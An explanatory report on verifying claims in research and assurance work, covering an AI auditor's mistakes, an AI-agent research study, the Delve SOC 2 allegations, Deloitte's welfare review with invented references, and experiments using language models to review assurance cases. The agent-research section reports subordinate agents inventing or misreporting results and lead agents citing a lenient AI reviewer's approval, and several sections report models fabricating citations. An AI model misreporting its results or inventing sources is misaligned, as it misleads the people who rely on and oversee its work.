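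In submission 284, the auditor wrongly flagged the use of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini as a critical problem because it said these models did not exist "as of January 2025". The audit is from October 2025, and the conference had itself used GPT-5 as a reviewer. The auditor probably relied on its training data instead of looking the names up. Its other main objections, that the submission contained no experimental results and no code for calculating the paper's statistics, do not depend on this mistake.

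The audit of paper 197 contains smaller errors that a second reader could have caught. It lists the paper's threshold for similar tools as 0.3 in one table and 0.45 in another, and marks the code as matching in both. The auditor also thought the code looked hand-written, although the conference required AI agents to do the coding. The auditor could not run the system because that needed paid access to a model.

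Matching numbers can also be weak evidence. In submission 157, a study of one person's work with an AI system, the auditor confirmed that the paper's count of 7,271 conversational turns matched a stored output file. The match shows that the number was copied correctly, but not that rerunning the analysis would reproduce it. The auditor also found that the submission had no code for one percentage, 17.2%, and that someone had typed in the study length as 37 days, although it was 38 days according to the project's own dates.

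Nobody has published the recall or precision of these audits. Experiments on a related task give some reason for caution. In *REPRO-Bench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to assess whether social science papers could be reproduced, and the best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time. Their own agent raised accuracy by a relative 71%, to about 37%. Those agents are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research*, people with AI assistance did better at a similar task than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI.

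### When the code is sound and the paper is not

Even a perfect code audit would miss faults in the research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and further money for computing, and one of the original paper's authors then graded its paper as a conference reviewer would. The agent's papers received 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

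The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty computing environments and providing a script to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the record of model calls, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subordinate agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. An auditor following the method used on submission 325 would probably have found real code behind the reported numbers.

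One question was how to build a detector that warns when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble the data it is suited to. The agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments were genuine, but a few failures cannot rule out untested signals. Nguyen's objection is an undercutting defeater, a doubt about the inference, and rerunning the code would not resolve it because that would only confirm that the same signals fail.

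Nguyen also recognised that much of the work repeated earlier research, which the code could not have revealed. The other agent had studied the traits that language models can adopt. David Africa, who co-wrote the original paper, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, given little justification for its small training set, and used a measure that might be circular. Code can implement all of these choices without error, so to see that they are poor, a critic has to know the subject and consider what a better experiment would look like.

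An AI can also serve as that critic. The agents could use a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It made several of the same objections, such as that the failures of six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general conclusion. Over fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright.

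The agents made poor use of these reviews. The reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to run a different experiment. In their final reports, they also cited as important context a more lenient AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Nobody had the authority to make the agents try a new approach.

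The original authors were not neutral judges either, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that some of their core team were publicly sceptical of imminent runaway AI progress. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but two research questions are still a very small sample. They also could not tell whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research or would reject any paper, because it was never given good research to review.

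## The Delve allegations: audit conclusions said to precede the evidence

The Agents4Science auditor examined one submission at a time. A critic with several hundred documents of the same kind can also compare them, and some faults are visible only by comparison. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers, writing as DeepDelver in *Delve* (2026), compared security reports prepared through Delve, an American company that sells compliance software. They accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve denies this, and the allegations were still unproven in late May 2026. The dispute is mainly about templates and a script for filling them in, and AI-written text is only a small part of it.

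### Who writes what in a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report describes how a company protects its customers' data and gives an independent accountant's opinion on those protections. No law requires one, but large customers often ask for one before they buy software. A Type I report covers whether suitable controls exist on a given date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, typically three months for Delve's customers.

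| Part of the report | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Opinion on the whole | The auditor |
| Signed statement that the report is accurate | The company's management |
| Description of the company's systems and security | The company |
| List of controls, such as daily backups | The company, often with help from a software platform |
| Tests of each control, and their results | The auditor |

The company also supplies the evidence, by hand or through a platform that collects it. The auditor decides what to test, examines the evidence and draws the conclusions.

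The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the attestation standards for this work. DeepDelver cites section AT-C 205 as requiring an auditor to stay independent, in fact and in appearance, throughout the engagement. According to DeepDelver, the auditor also may not take on management's responsibilities or advocate for what they are examining. A platform that helped choose the controls and collected the evidence would face a self-review threat if it also wrote the test results.

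Money can compromise the auditor too. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which does not mention Delve, lists undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats when auditors have business arrangements with platforms. For example, an auditor who gets most of their clients from one platform has a reason not to fail those clients. KPMG has its own SOC practice, so it has an interest in stressing the auditor's role, but the concern is reasonable.

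### What DeepDelver alleged

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and took it through Y Combinator, a startup investor. They promised to use AI agents to make companies compliant in days. In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed several hundred customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver's post followed on 18 March 2026, according to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*.

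The group had the spreadsheet, the drafts, their own access to Delve's platform, and some final reports. Their post cites no working papers from the auditors, which would show what the auditors tested and when.

According to DeepDelver, a customer added only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart to each draft. Everything else came from Delve's template, including the auditor's opinion and the test results. DeepDelver says that the audit firms then signed without checking, and that one firm, Accorp, handled most of the SOC 2 reports. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

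The group also says that Delve's platform supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes for a board meeting, responses to three simulated security incidents, and a risk assessment with ten risks already entered. The writer's employer adopted the minutes although the meeting had never taken place. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve itself marked security training, background checks and laptop checks as complete for employees who had done none of them.

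The writer admits that their employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when these led it to give its own customers false answers. People rarely invent admissions like this, which makes the account more believable. But the employer's conduct also gives the writer a motive to blame Delve.

### Delve's answer and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not conduct audits or issue reports. It describes Delve as an automation platform that helps customers implement controls and gives auditors access to the evidence. Independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network.

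Delve also says that similar language across reports is normal, because many compliance platforms use a fixed set of controls based on common standards, and that the auditors provide the report templates. It describes the board minutes and other pre-filled forms as starting points that customers must review and change. On this view, a customer who signs minutes for a meeting that never happened has created the false record. This defence does not cover the allegation about employees' checks, which Delve rejects with a general denial that it fakes evidence.

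Kaushik later blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He said the attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and mixed it with fabricated claims. But he also called the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so Delve does not dispute that the spreadsheet is real, and how someone obtained it has little bearing on what it shows.

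In the same statement, Kaushik concedes that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits, and halting any automation that touched audit workflows. The halt implies that some such automation existed, but not that it wrote the auditors' conclusions.

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported on 9 April that Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme. Kocalar described the removal as "parting ways". Neither that decision nor Delve's changes establishes that anyone fabricated a report. Chio (2026), who runs a company that sells software for assessing suppliers, wrote on 21 May in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven. Meanwhile, KPMG notes, the AICPA had issued guidance to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms'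 work, on risks in how auditors perform SOC 2 audits in general.

### How much of it AI wrote

DeepDelver describes the product as "practically devoid of any real AI". They say that customers clicked through forms with the same default text for everyone, and that a script copied company names and other details into a report template. Kaushik replies that the post ignores more than 600 automated tests, and that it admits Delve's AI completed 70% of a security questionnaire. But automated tests don't necessarily use AI, and neither side says how much of the reports or evidence a language model wrote.

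The questionnaire tool shows how AI can spread a false claim. The writer's employer used it to answer customers' security questions, and it drew on the company's policies. According to DeepDelver, it therefore repeated two false claims from those policies: that the company managed its laptops centrally, and that it had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system.

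The platform also had a chatbot, which the writer says flagged the evidence on the platform as insufficient more than half the time. If that is right, there were serious warnings before any auditor signed, and nobody had to act on them. But the chatbot apparently had little information beyond which form was open, so it might have flagged sound evidence as well.

### Searching hundreds of reports for the same text

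DeepDelver had text versions of 575 leaked files. Of these, 81 were forms for another standard and 494 were SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. The group searched the 494 reports for three awkwardly written passages. Two appeared in 493 reports and the third in 492.

Chio and others took the search to show that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, but long documents can share a few sentences and differ elsewhere. The sentence the group presents as typical also comes from the description of the company's systems, which the company is supposed to write. A platform may help with that part, and DeepDelver acknowledges that other platforms do. The shared wording is therefore compatible with Delve's defence, although the description may still be false. For example, it mentions security software that scans every device automatically, which the writer's employer had never installed.

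Identical test results are harder to explain, because the auditor should have written them after examining each company separately. DeepDelver reports that the tests and results were the same in all 259 Type II reports. One company had replaced the standard description with its own detailed one, yet its report contained the same tests and results, so many of the security measures it described went untested.

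Small errors gave the group further clues about how the drafts came into being:

- Someone had typed "sdf" and similar nonsense into some rows of the spreadsheet, and the same letters appeared in the matching reports.
- In early August 2025, the word "The" appeared at the start of one sentence. Earlier reports lacked it and later ones had it.
- One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion.

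These are good evidence that a script produced the drafts from a master template, but they cannot show whether Delve or an auditor wrote the results in that template, or whether an auditor tested anything afterwards.

The group also compared 322 public web pages where Delve's customers listed their security controls, and 321 showed the same 51 controls. According to DeepDelver, a customer could publish this page, with every control marked as complete, before doing any work. The comparison does not depend on the leak, and anyone can repeat it while the pages are online.

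### Whether the conclusion came before the evidence

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the accusation as audit conclusions written before the observation periods had ended. In a Type II audit, the company operates its controls for the whole period. The auditor tests samples of the evidence this produces, records the results and then signs an opinion. An auditor can plan a test before the period begins but cannot know its result. A critic can therefore compare the date of each conclusion with the dates of the evidence and the end of the period.

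DeepDelver could establish part of the order of events without dates. Some drafts already contained the audit opinion and test results, although the customer had not yet filled in the company description, the diagram or the signature. Somebody had therefore written "no exceptions noted", the standard phrase for a passed test, before the company had described what the auditor was to examine.

This does not prove that the results came before all the evidence. Screenshots and other records were stored elsewhere on the platform, where an auditor might already have seen them. The results might also have been placeholders for the auditor to replace.

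Delve's own account makes the first explanation less likely. Delve says the customer receives a draft report to edit, and "next" the auditors independently test the controls. If that draft already contained results, as the leaked ones did, the results came before the tests. Delve's wording leaves unclear whether Delve or the auditors supply the draft.

Placeholders would be a poor design even with honest auditors, because if an auditor forgot a test, the report would still show a pass. The form fails open, like the hook that lets a command through when it breaks. Leaving results blank until the auditor fills them in would make the omission obvious.

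If auditors did replace placeholders, some final reports should differ from the drafts. DeepDelver says none do, apart from the auditor's digital signature, and gives two customers' reports as examples. But an auditor who tested every control and found no problems would also leave the text unchanged. Dated working papers could settle the matter by showing which records the auditors sampled and when. The edit history of the drafts would show who first entered the results.

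Some of the results also describe tests that DeepDelver says were impossible. In one, the auditor samples new contractors and inspects their confidentiality agreements, but DeepDelver says their own employer had no contractors. If that is true, the result is false regardless of when someone wrote it. The claim depends on an anonymous witness, though an investigator could check it against the company's payments.

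### The odds of 259 uneventful periods

All 259 Type II reports said that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents because none had occurred. They also said that no customer had left and nobody in a key position had changed roles significantly. Each statement is plausible for one small company over three months, but Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* argues that a record of zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny.

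A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that each company has the same chance p of getting through the period without a given event, and that one company's luck doesn't affect another's. The chance that all 259 get through is then

p × p × … × p = p²⁵⁹.

| Chance that one company has no such event | Chance that all 259 have none |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 77% |
| 99% | 7.4% |
| 95% | About 1 in 590,000 |
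| 90% | About 1 in 710 billion |

All 259 records would have an even chance of being clean if each company's risk of an incident were about 1 in 370. That risk is low, but young companies with little monitoring may report very few incidents, and DeepDelver does not rule out that there were none. Losing a customer is much more common. Even if nine in ten companies kept every customer for three months, 259 records without a loss would be practically impossible. The best test of uniform results is therefore the most common event that the reports rule out.

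If some companies have a better chance than others, a perfect record is even less likely for the same average chance. Double counting matters more to the calculation. The leaked files include test entries and repeated drafts, so the 259 reports do not represent 259 separate companies. But even with 150 separate companies and a 90% chance for each, the odds of a perfect record would still be about 1 in 7 million.

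The bigger limitation is that these reports were drafts. If the results were placeholders, they would be uniform whatever had happened at the companies, and the calculation would only confirm that nobody had replaced them yet. The calculation would count against the auditors if the final reports contained the same statements. It also isn't needed to show that the text was copied, because all 259 reports omit the same word in "because there no security incidents".

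### What a reader can check in a single report

Most people who receive a SOC 2 report have no others to compare it with, but they could still have found two of the faults that DeepDelver describes. Under one control, the company maintains insurance against cyberattacks. The auditor reported being unable to test this control because no cyber incidents had occurred, but an auditor can test it without an incident by asking to see the insurance policy.

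The other fault, according to DeepDelver, is that management's statement in every Type II report through Accorp referred to all five SOC 2 categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), while the tests covered only security. A reader can find this by checking the report for tests of each category in the statement.

The type of evidence also matters. DeepDelver says that employees uploaded screenshots of their laptop settings once, with nothing to identify the laptop. Such a screenshot cannot show whose laptop it was, or that the settings stayed the same for three months. KPMG warns against the same mistake with security alerts, because one alert proves that a monitoring system is running, but not that anyone dealt with its alerts throughout the period.

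IANS advises companies to ask whether their auditor designed the tests and whether the platform supplied any conclusions in advance. It also suggests picking five to ten controls at random and checking that current evidence exists for each. Several large customers of the writer's employer accepted the company's report without reading it, but stricter ones wanted proof of its claims. The company had no penetration test to show them because nobody had carried one out.

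## A government assurance review with invented references

References are often the easiest evidence for an outsider to check, because many sources are public. In 2025 an Australian academic noticed that a review of a government welfare system by Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, cited a book that does not exist. Deloitte's staff had used language models to analyse computer code, shorten one passage and complete the references.

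### The review and its errors

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules and software that suspends or cancels payments to people on income support who miss their obligations. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte examined the software against the law and the department's own rules from December 2024 to June 2025. The firm delivered a statement of assurance in June and a final report dated 4 July. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system operated lawfully, according to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a statement from the welfare advocacy body ACOSS.

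Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the first error while reading the final report. The report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He then alerted the press, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

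On 22 August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations an enquiry that the department later released under freedom-of-information law. It listed two books that Crawford confirmed she had never written, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist, and an article by Terry Carney with the wrong title. Deloitte had cited one of the two books in six footnotes of the final report, each time with page numbers.

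Five days later the journalist sent a second list. The final report quoted a judge in *Amato*, a court case about automated welfare debts, on the evidence that officials need before they claim a debt. The quotation doesn't appear in the judge's orders. Deloitte attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26, which the orders don't have, and gave the case a citation that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

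The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations then checked the references one by one and could not find at least a dozen of the works cited. One was a 2014 speech attributed to "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry". The department's checker found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, but nobody with the combined name.

### What Deloitte disclosed and refunded

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter dated 2 September, which the Department of Finance has released. The employment department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the welfare system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI system, for two tasks that the letter calls "publishing related". The team asked them to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete a source list and draft citations according to a style guide. A model told to complete a citation may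 fill a gap with a plausible title or page number, which would explain why so many of the false references contain real names and journals.

The corrected report, dated 26 September and published on 3 October, removed the false quotation and the invented works, and disclosed the use of a language model. *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article, quotes the disclosure, which describes a tool chain based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and hosted on the department's systems.

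That disclosure covers the approved code analysis, but Deloitte had blamed the errors on the tools it used for the references and the summary. Deloitte's list of changes to the report does not mention those tools. The update note, which Willison (2025) reproduces, does not attribute the errors to any tool. A reader of the corrected report could easily conclude that the approved tool had invented the references.

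Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. The employment department disputed this, saying that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI. The employment department also asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment, A$97,587.11 of a contract worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte agreed.

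### Three questions about a reference

A critic can ask whether a source exists, whether it says what the author claims, and whether it is strong enough evidence for the author's conclusion, with each question harder to answer than the one before.

A program can answer much of the first question alone by looking up the author, title and identifier in catalogues. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, has a program that searches the web and academic databases for each cited paper. By the company's own figure, the program is more than 99% accurate (Fortune, 2026), but a single percentage does not separate recall from precision.

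When most references are genuine, even an accurate program can raise many false alarms. Suppose a program correctly classifies 99% of genuine references and 99% of invented ones, and checks 10,000 references of which 100 are invented. It would flag 99 invented references and 99 genuine ones (1% of 9,900). Half of its alarms would be false, so a person would still have to check each flagged reference.

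A reference can also be partly real. The Carney reference had the right author, journal, year and issue but the wrong title. Nature (2026) describes a similar case, in which a researcher named Cabanac found a citation to his own work. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation named a journal that had never published it and an identifier that did not lead to it. A strict program would classify both references as invented, while a lenient one might accept them. The *Amato* citation could pass even a strict program if it checked only the case number, because a case with that number exists.

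People also make mistakes when checking references. Five footnotes in Deloitte's final report cited an Ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. The department's checker noticed the wrong number in three of them but marked the other two accurate, whereas a program would at least have treated all five the same way.

The critic needs the source's text to answer the second question. A program with that text can search for a direct quotation, which would have caught the false *Amato* quotation and shown that another, attributed to paragraph 30, came from paragraph 9. A paraphrase is harder to check because a person or language model has to understand both passages, just as an auditor of research code has to read what a function does and not only its name. The department's checker recorded only whether each source existed and whether its details were right, so "Accurate" in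 that table doesn't mean that the source supports Deloitte's sentence.

The dispute over Carney's article shows why a catalogue search can't settle the third question. Deloitte cited the article in support of a recommendation to build the welfare software from flexible modules. The journalist objected that Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning overly rigid conditions on payments. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that modules would make it easier to treat complicated cases individually. Deloitte's argument for modules may be a good one, but it doesn't show that Carney's article supports the recommendation. Someone who knows enough about welfare administration to judge the connection has to read the article.

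### GPTZero's findings at other firms

Invented references have since turned up in publications by the other three of the four largest accounting firms. GPTZero ran an automated search for reports with suspect citations and published its findings in a series that includes *Chasing the Hallucinations*. The PwC reports it found were marketing for consulting work, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026), so less depended on their accuracy than on that of a government assurance review.

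GPTZero found that 60% of the references in a December 2025 EY report on the security of loyalty programmes appeared to be invented, according to Development Corporate's *AI Hallucinations in Consulting Reports Are Now an Enterprise Due Diligence Crisis*. GPTZero also found that only 5 of the 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI agents pointed accurately to real sources, and classed the titles of the other 40 as fake, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. But a false title does not always mean an invented source, as the Carney reference shows.

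The most serious finding concerns *Transforming Governance*, a 2025 PwC Middle East report that promoted a framework named "Citizen Pulse" and claimed that governments in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. According to Business Standard's *PwC reports riddled with AI-generated errors, fake citations*, GPTZero found little public evidence that the framework existed outside the report, and none of the cited sources supported the claim about the four governments. The framework could still exist unpublished, but PwC would then have to show who uses it.

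EY and KPMG withdrew their reports. PwC told the Financial Times that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations" and that it expects staff to follow quality-control procedures, but it did not explain why the errors had not been caught. *Transforming Governance* would need more than corrected citations if its claim about the four governments is false.

GPTZero benefits from publicity about invented references because it sells a tool for finding them. It also chose which reports to publicise, so its results cannot show how common the problem is. But anyone can repeat a search for a missing source, and the Financial Times verified the PwC findings.

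GPTZero's claims about who wrote the text are weaker evidence. Its detector gave an 84% chance that AI had written all of *Transforming Governance*, and 100% once it ignored the references and other end matter. Critics often fault such detectors for false positives, and readers cannot check the score against a source. An invented reference does not prove that AI wrote the surrounding text either. Fortune reports that GPTZero found invented citations in peer-reviewed papers from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, but only about half of those papers seemed to be AI-generated or to have involved heavy use of AI.

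### Why quality control missed the errors

Deloitte has given two accounts of its checks. In its September letter, Deloitte said staff had reviewed the models' output in line with the firm's training and policies, and had caught some errors but not all. In an apology to the employment department on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first account suggests that the process was too weak, and the second that staff didn't follow it. These problems would need different remedies.

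The errors were probably easier to miss because the team used the tools on the references after the review had ended, so anyone who had approved an earlier draft might never have seen the invented titles. The team also regarded the task as formatting. People checking a footnote's format look at italics and page numbers, which can be correct even in an invented reference.

The department made the same mistake before publication. On 1 July one of its officials sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", which included broken links in eleven footnotes. The list did not mention the references to the Crawford books, which had no links. Elsewhere in the notes, two web addresses ended in fragments such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which look like source labels copied from a chatbot's answer. Even in the department's later check, the checker marked one of these references accurate.

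Rudge had no access to Deloitte's files or drafts. He recognised the problem because he knew Crawford's work, and she could confirm it immediately. Neither needed special software. A member of Deloitte's team could have searched the publisher's catalogue for the book, but only if somebody had thought of the footnote as a claim that needed checking.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed what the firm called an "Independent Review" of the two documents. Colleagues in the same firm are better placed to review the work than the original team, but they still face a self-review threat under the accountants' code of ethics. Their review may have missed some errors. In February 2026, the department published a third version of the final report "to address identified corrections", but its notice didn't list them.

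### Whether the recommendations survived

From the first day, Deloitte said that the errors did not affect the substance of the report. On 22 August it told the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. The journalist's second enquiry then showed that the body of the report also contained an invented quotation. Deloitte corrected the passage and said again that its findings and recommendations were unchanged.

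The main finding probably still holds. Deloitte based it largely on the software, the department's documents and interviews with staff, none of which depends on whether Crawford wrote a particular book. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, a public watchdog, separately found that payment cancellations under the framework were unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, a copy of a Guardian article, reports that Rudge himself hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agreed with other evidence. But outsiders cannot check the interview records, which Deloitte and the department keep on file, and a language model helped to analyse the code.

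The legal and policy arguments have weaker support. In its first list of corrections, Deloitte replaced all six citations of the invented Crawford book with a single chapter that Crawford had written with two colleagues, and gave no page numbers. It replaced the invented Adams article on social security with a real article by Adams on the structure of the Information Commissioner's office, and added a second source on regulation. Deloitte was looking for sources to fit sentences it had already written, much as DeepDelver accused Delve of writing audit results before the tests. If a sentence stays the same after its source is removed, either it never depended on that source or it has lost its support. Deloitte didn't specify in its letters which applies to each sentence.

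The shorter document, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), lists a review of academic literature among its methods and, in a footnote, cites the invented Crawford book as an example of the literature reviewed. The corrected version, *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, still lists the literature review, but the footnote now cites an article by Carney.

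## Experiments with language models as reviewers of assurance cases

Rudge spotted the invented book because he knew the supposed author's work. Reviewers of an assurance case (also called a safety case) rarely get such an easy clue, and they have much more to read. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues note in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) that the case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up commenting mainly on its presentation. Several research groups have tested whether language models could do some of this reviewing, using cases written by people.

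### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles hold pieces of evidence, which it calls solutions. An optional parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the author divided a goal into smaller ones. Black-headed arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it, and white-headed arrows lead to context, such as a definition.

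A case for the deletion policy might start with four boxes. Researchers usually give models a text version of the diagram, with indentation in place of arrows:

```
G1   Somebody notices any improper deletion within a week
 ├─ G2   Every deletion leaves an entry in the log
 │   └─ Sn1   Results of deleting a test record by every route
 └─ G3   Somebody reads all new log entries each week
```

The test results in Sn1 support G2. Nothing supports G3, so G1 is unsupported too, however good the test results are. An author who knows that a goal is unfinished can mark it with a small hollow diamond. Otherwise the reviewer has to notice that no arrow leaves the goal's box.

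Missing evidence is easier to spot in a GSN diagram than weak evidence. If the author put the calendar entry titled "log review" beneath G3, the diagram would look complete, but the claim would still be unsupported.

### Four models and 960 reviews

The GSN standard gives reviewers four criteria, in order of difficulty. Yu and colleagues, who work at two Canadian universities, wrote a set of prompts for each:

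- **Argument comprehension:** the reviewer traces each claim to its evidence, for example from G1 through G2 to Sn1.
- **Well-formedness:** the reviewer looks for structural errors, such as a circular argument, two goals with the same label, or a goal like G3 with nothing beneath it.
- **Expressive sufficiency:** the reviewer checks that the text is complete and unambiguous. In G1, for instance, somebody has to define "improper".
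- **Argument criticism and defeat:** the reviewer asks whether the evidence is enough for the claim and looks for defeaters. The tests in Sn1 might predate a new way of deleting records.

The researchers used five published assurance cases: three on automated driving or driver assistance, one on a patient-controlled pain-relief pump, and one on the security of an instant-messaging server. The models reviewed four, and the fifth served as a worked example. The largest of the five had 76 elements, so all were far shorter than 500 pages.

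The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All four are now well behind current models. The shortest prompt explained GSN and the criterion. A longer one also told the model to name each issue, describe it and suggest a repair, and the fullest prompt added the worked example. The researchers ran every combination five times, because a model's answers vary, which produced

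4 models × 4 cases × 4 criteria × 3 prompts × 5 runs = 960 reviews.

They had no list of the real faults in these cases, so they could not calculate recall or precision. Instead, one of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three measures, after agreeing on guidelines with a senior colleague. Informativeness is how concretely the review explains its findings, coherence is how free it is of invented content, and usefulness is how much it would help the person who wrote the case. With the fullest prompt, the ratings averaged over the four criteria were:

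| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Every model explained its findings well, but the findings were only moderately useful. With the shortest prompt, the reviews were often too general to act on, and GPT-4o's usefulness score averaged 4.4, where lower is better. Telling GPT-4o to work in steps improved its average to about 3.

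The longer prompts improved accuracy less than informativeness. GPT-4.1's informativeness score improved from 3.2 with the shortest prompt to 1.3 with the fullest (lower is better), while its coherence score stayed at 2.2. The other models' coherence scores improved by half a point at most. The informativeness scores may overstate the benefit of the longer prompts, because the rater gave credit for describing each issue and suggesting a repair, which those prompts told the models to do.

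### Real faults and invented ones

The published case for the pump uses the label G3 for two different goals. The first is that the design mitigates overinfusion, meaning too much of the drug, and it has no smaller goals or evidence beneath it. The second is that the design mitigates underinfusion, and it has both. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the overinfusion goal had no support and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked support, which is wrong for the underinfusion goal. Yu and colleagues think the duplicate label caused the error, which a reader has to check the diagram to find.

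A short program that lists every goal with nothing beneath it and every label that appears twice would have found this kind of fault more reliably. All four models missed some unsupported goals. GPT-4.1 once found all five duplicated labels in the pump case, but the models could be relied on to find only about half. It would make sense to run such a program first and have the model judge whether the evidence fits the claims.

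The models were least useful on expressive sufficiency. Some goals refer to outside documents that the researchers did not have, and the models wrongly treated these references as faults. A critic that hasn't seen a document can report that, but it can't conclude that the evidence is missing.

Other findings were effectively questions. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that two goals in a self-driving case rely on the same operational testing logs, and that the argument fails if those logs don't cover both design and operation. The doubt is sensible, but the model did not have the logs, so someone still has to check whether they cover both.

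Each model also graded every case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The models hardly agreed on which cases were better, although the average grades all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A company should therefore not treat one model's grade as a verdict on its safety case.

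Yu and colleagues conclude that models can help human reviewers but not replace them. That conclusion is reasonable, but no one reviewed the four cases without a model for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much the models would add.

### Models that search for defeaters

Other researchers have concentrated on the hardest of the four criteria. *CoDefeater* describes an early test with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. The researchers gave it one claim at a time and compared its answers with 123 defeaters that people had already recorded. Of these, 103 were for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams, and 20 were for the battery of a small drone. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

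Recall was high if partial matches count, although two of the researchers decided what matched. The researchers did not report what share of the model's suggestions were bad, but some were far-fetched, such as doubts based on budget constraints.

GPT-3.5's misses often involved an assumption that the claim left unstated. For example, one claim is that the accelerator's equipment will trigger a beam shutdown only if it detects the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts, unlike GPT-3.5, asked whether 10 MHz was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal might wrongly indicate that all was well.

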